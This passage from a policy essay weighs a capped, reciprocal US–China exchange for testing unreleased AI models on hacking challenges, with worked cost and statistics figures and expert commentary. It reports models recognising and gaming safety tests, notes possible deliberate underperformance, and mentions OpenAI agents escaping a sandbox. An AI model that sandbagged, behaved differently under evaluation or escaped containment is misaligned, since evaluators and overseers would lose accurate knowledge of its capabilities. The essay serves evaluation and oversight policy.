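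Someone who accepted all three premises could still object that a low score on the test is too weak as evidence to justify the political effort. That evidence is getting weaker as models get better at recognising tests. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports Neo Research's finding that Chinese models, including Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, could tell when someone was evaluating them. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no such awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months. DeepSeek's model wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was probably fictional.

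This is a serious objection to testing how a model behaves, such as whether it lies. It matters less for hacking challenges, which are plainly exercises. Recognising one would not lower a model's score unless the model deliberately underperformed or its developer had trained it to do so. A first exchange should therefore test an ability and treat the result as a minimum, which could show that a model is dangerous but not that it is safe.

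Each government can already test the other's public models without permission, but Chinese testers have less to work with. American testers can examine Chinese open-weight models, as they did with Kimi K3. Li Xiaojian, chief executive of Fangcun AI, a Chinese company that recently published an independent assessment of DeepSeek's 4.1 model, told Global Times that limited access to the internals of closed models can constrain independent researchers (*Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety*).

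Permission mainly gives evaluators access in the weeks before release, which is more valuable when the developer cannot undo the release. A company can add filters to a closed model or switch it off, as Anthropic did in June, but nobody can recall published weights. Washington would therefore gain more from testing a Chinese model early if its weights were about to be published than if it were closed. Beijing would gain supervised access to American models that its testers may otherwise be unable to use.

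Even companies in the same country find such exchanges difficult. Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed earlier in 2026 to stress-test each other's public models, according to *AISN #82* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Governments exchanging unreleased models would be attempting something harder, with fewer shared laws.

### One exchange, worked in numbers

Suppose each government tests one unreleased model from the other country on these invented terms:

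- The test has 40 hacking challenges on isolated practice computers, with ten attempts at each and up to 100 messages per attempt.
- Each side may send 50,000 messages, of which 40,000 are for the test and 10,000 for setting it up, and no more than 10,000 in a day.
- Each side names eight testers, who have 20 business days.
- The developer leaves its safeguards on, but its software marks every blocked request as blocked, so testers don't mistake a refusal for a failure.
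- The report lists how many challenges the model solved, how many it failed, how many the safeguards blocked and any faults in the tools. It goes to both governments, and neither publishes it.

Hacking is a better subject for a first test than biology, partly for legal reasons. A Chinese draft rule from October would ban the export of certain techniques for genetically modifying pathogens, according to National Law Review's *China's Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026). If the rule took effect, a Chinese tester who typed such a technique into an American company's interface could be breaking it.

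Each government would write its own challenges, because if they agreed on one set in advance, either could pass it to its developers, who could train their models on it. Before testing began, each side would send the other the hash of its challenge file, so that the developer could later confirm that the evaluator had not swapped in different challenges.

The month might run as follows:

1. On days 1 to 5, the testers connect their software to the model and fix any faults, using the 10,000 spare messages.
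2. On days 6 to 9, they run the test at 10,000 messages a day.
3. On days 10 to 14, the developer reruns the successful attempts to check them.
4. On days 15 to 20, the two sides write the report and argue about it.

The computing would cost far less than paying sixteen testers for a month. If the record sent with each message averaged 20,000 tokens, 50,000 messages would use a billion tokens. At the running cost RAND estimated in 2024, less than half a cent per thousand tokens, that would come to under $5,000.

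Suppose the model solved 18 of the 40 challenges, as o1 did when the US institute tested it in 2024. That is 45%. If the challenges were a random sample of similar ones, the 95% margin of error would be

1.96 × √(0.45 × 0.55 / 40) ≈ 0.15

or 15 percentage points. The model's true rate on such challenges could then be anywhere from about 30% to 60%. A test of this size would reveal a large jump in ability but couldn't separate two models of similar skill.

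American testers could improve on this by first running the same challenges in private on the Chinese developer's previous open-weight model. If the new model solved six challenges that the old one had failed, and failed none that the old one had solved, the improvement would probably be real. If the two models were equally able, all six differences would favour the newer one only once in 64 cases, or (½)⁶. Chinese testers couldn't make the same comparison with an earlier closed American model without showing their questions to its developer.

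The 2024 format would probably be too easy for current models, given that GPT-6 Astra completed simulated attacks through software suppliers in UK AISI's tests. Harder tasks take more messages, and if each attempt needed 500, the same 40,000 messages would allow only 80 attempts, or five at each of 16 challenges. A model that failed a challenge five times could still have a 45% success rate on it, since a model with that rate would fail all five attempts about 5% of the time. The two governments would have to choose between a larger message cap and a less conclusive result.

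Even with the cap, the evaluator would collect many valuable answers. In the 2024 test, 35% of attempts succeeded. At that rate, the 400 attempts here would give the evaluating government about 140 worked solutions to hacking problems from an unreleased model, which would be useful examples for training its own.

The table shows what each country would gain and lose if the American model were closed and the Chinese developer planned to publish its model's weights.

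| Country | What it would learn | What it would give away |
|---|---|---|
| United States | A minimum for the Chinese model's hacking ability before anyone can download it, and the Chinese testers' challenges if the American company passes them on | Up to 50,000 answers from an unreleased closed model, and its own 40 challenges |
| China | A minimum for the American model's hacking ability, which it may have no other way to measure, and the American testers' challenges if the Chinese company passes them on | Up to 50,000 answers from a model it will soon publish anyway, and its own 40 challenges |

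The United States would give away more than China. To make the exchange more equal, American negotiators could ask for a Chinese model with reduced safeguards, or for a promise that the developer would not publish the weights until the report was finished. Beijing might find the promise easier to accept, because it would delay the release by a month at most. The negotiators could also ask to test a Chinese model that the developer planned to keep closed.

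None of these terms would stop a dishonest developer from submitting a weaker model, so the report should state only that the model solved at least 18 challenges under these conditions. The exchange also does not require delaying a release. A government that received an alarming report could use the time before release to warn its hospitals and power companies, which is probably the main practical benefit.

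### How far experts think the two governments will go

Most expert comment in late 2026 was about the AI dialogue and the incident-reporting channel. Both are smaller steps than letting a rival test an unreleased model, so doubts about them apply even more strongly to that kind of access.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the limited results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship allows. In remarks reported by VOA, the US government-funded broadcaster, he said China is behind the United States in AI but close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any cooperation. He still thinks dialogue can help both governments understand the risks.

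The November summit mostly supports his view. China's account of the Shenzhen meeting promised more cooperation on AI but included no major breakthrough. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement after the talks included the understanding that humans should stay involved in military decisions.

Kyle Chan of Brookings agrees that a grand bargain or an arms control treaty for AI is very unlikely for now, but he is more hopeful about small steps. He told The Straits Times (*What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*) that President Trump's confidence in the American lead gives the president room to approve discussions. In China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), Chan recommended "selective sharing", starting with limited information about incidents, some of it already public. A capped test would fit that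 approach, though he did not propose one.

If Chan is right about Trump's confidence, the opportunity may be shrinking. China Daily reported that Bloomberg Intelligence put the leading Chinese models about 3% behind their American rivals on benchmark scores in October, down from 15% earlier in the year. A president who felt less secure about the lead might approve less access, and Beijing, by Singer and Sheehan's account, would become more protective.

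Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment comes closest to discussing tests. He thinks technical exchanges could improve safety without binding either side, and he named two subjects: evaluating the risk of losing control of AI, and testing systems that behave differently when they recognise a test. He also asked how to build sandboxes (sealed environments for running a model during tests) that actually contain the model.

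Bucknall and colleagues recall that in the early 1960s the United States shared the basic design of Permissive Action Links, devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation, with the Soviet Union. The early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons. Washington could probably share a good deal about building a secure sandbox for the same reason, and Beijing has a reason to want the information after OpenAI's agents escaped from their sandbox. Details of how models escaped would be more sensitive, because they would also show an attacker what to try.

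James Andrew Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has negotiated with China, rejects arms control as a model for now. He cites different perceptions of risk and a lack of the data needed for negotiations, and prefers standards, principles and guidelines. Bucknall and colleagues similarly consider protocols easier than evaluations. A few reciprocal tests could supply some of the missing data, but they would have to come after the standards.

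Some former American officials support talks for a less cooperative reason. Chow reported that Jeannette Chu, who handled export controls at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, called dialogue a matter of "self-preservation" and spoke of understanding China's vulnerabilities and how to exploit them. Chinese officials who read her remarks would have good reason to ask whether American testers wanted to reduce a shared danger or find weaknesses.

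The War on the Rocks essay treats the September agreement as a confidence-building measure and finds some grounds for optimism in the Cold War. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and used it during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973. In 1987 they added Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which expanded in 2013 to cover cyber crises. The centers came 24 years after the hotline, while AI models become outdated within months. The essay also doubts that AI arms control is feasible, partly because states don't want to disclose their capabilities. Model testing would meet the same reluctance, since its purpose is to disclose capabilities.

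Observers of Chinese policy disagree about whether the United States and China must build trust before they can cooperate. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University said that an incident channel requires only that both sides recognise they share vulnerabilities (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). George Chen of The Asia Group, an American advisory firm, expects substantive progress only after the two governments have built trust. He said Beijing sees Washington's "zero sum" approach as the main problem, but he expects cooperation on some common interests.

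For a capped test, Sun's view fits successes, which the developer can rerun itself. Chen's view fits failures, which mean little unless the evaluator trusts that the developer supplied the right model.

Manoj Harjani of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore raised a different problem, that the incident channel leaves out the private sector. Governments might be able to run a hotline without the companies, but they would need them for a reciprocal test, because the companies own the models and would have to run them for a rival state's testers.
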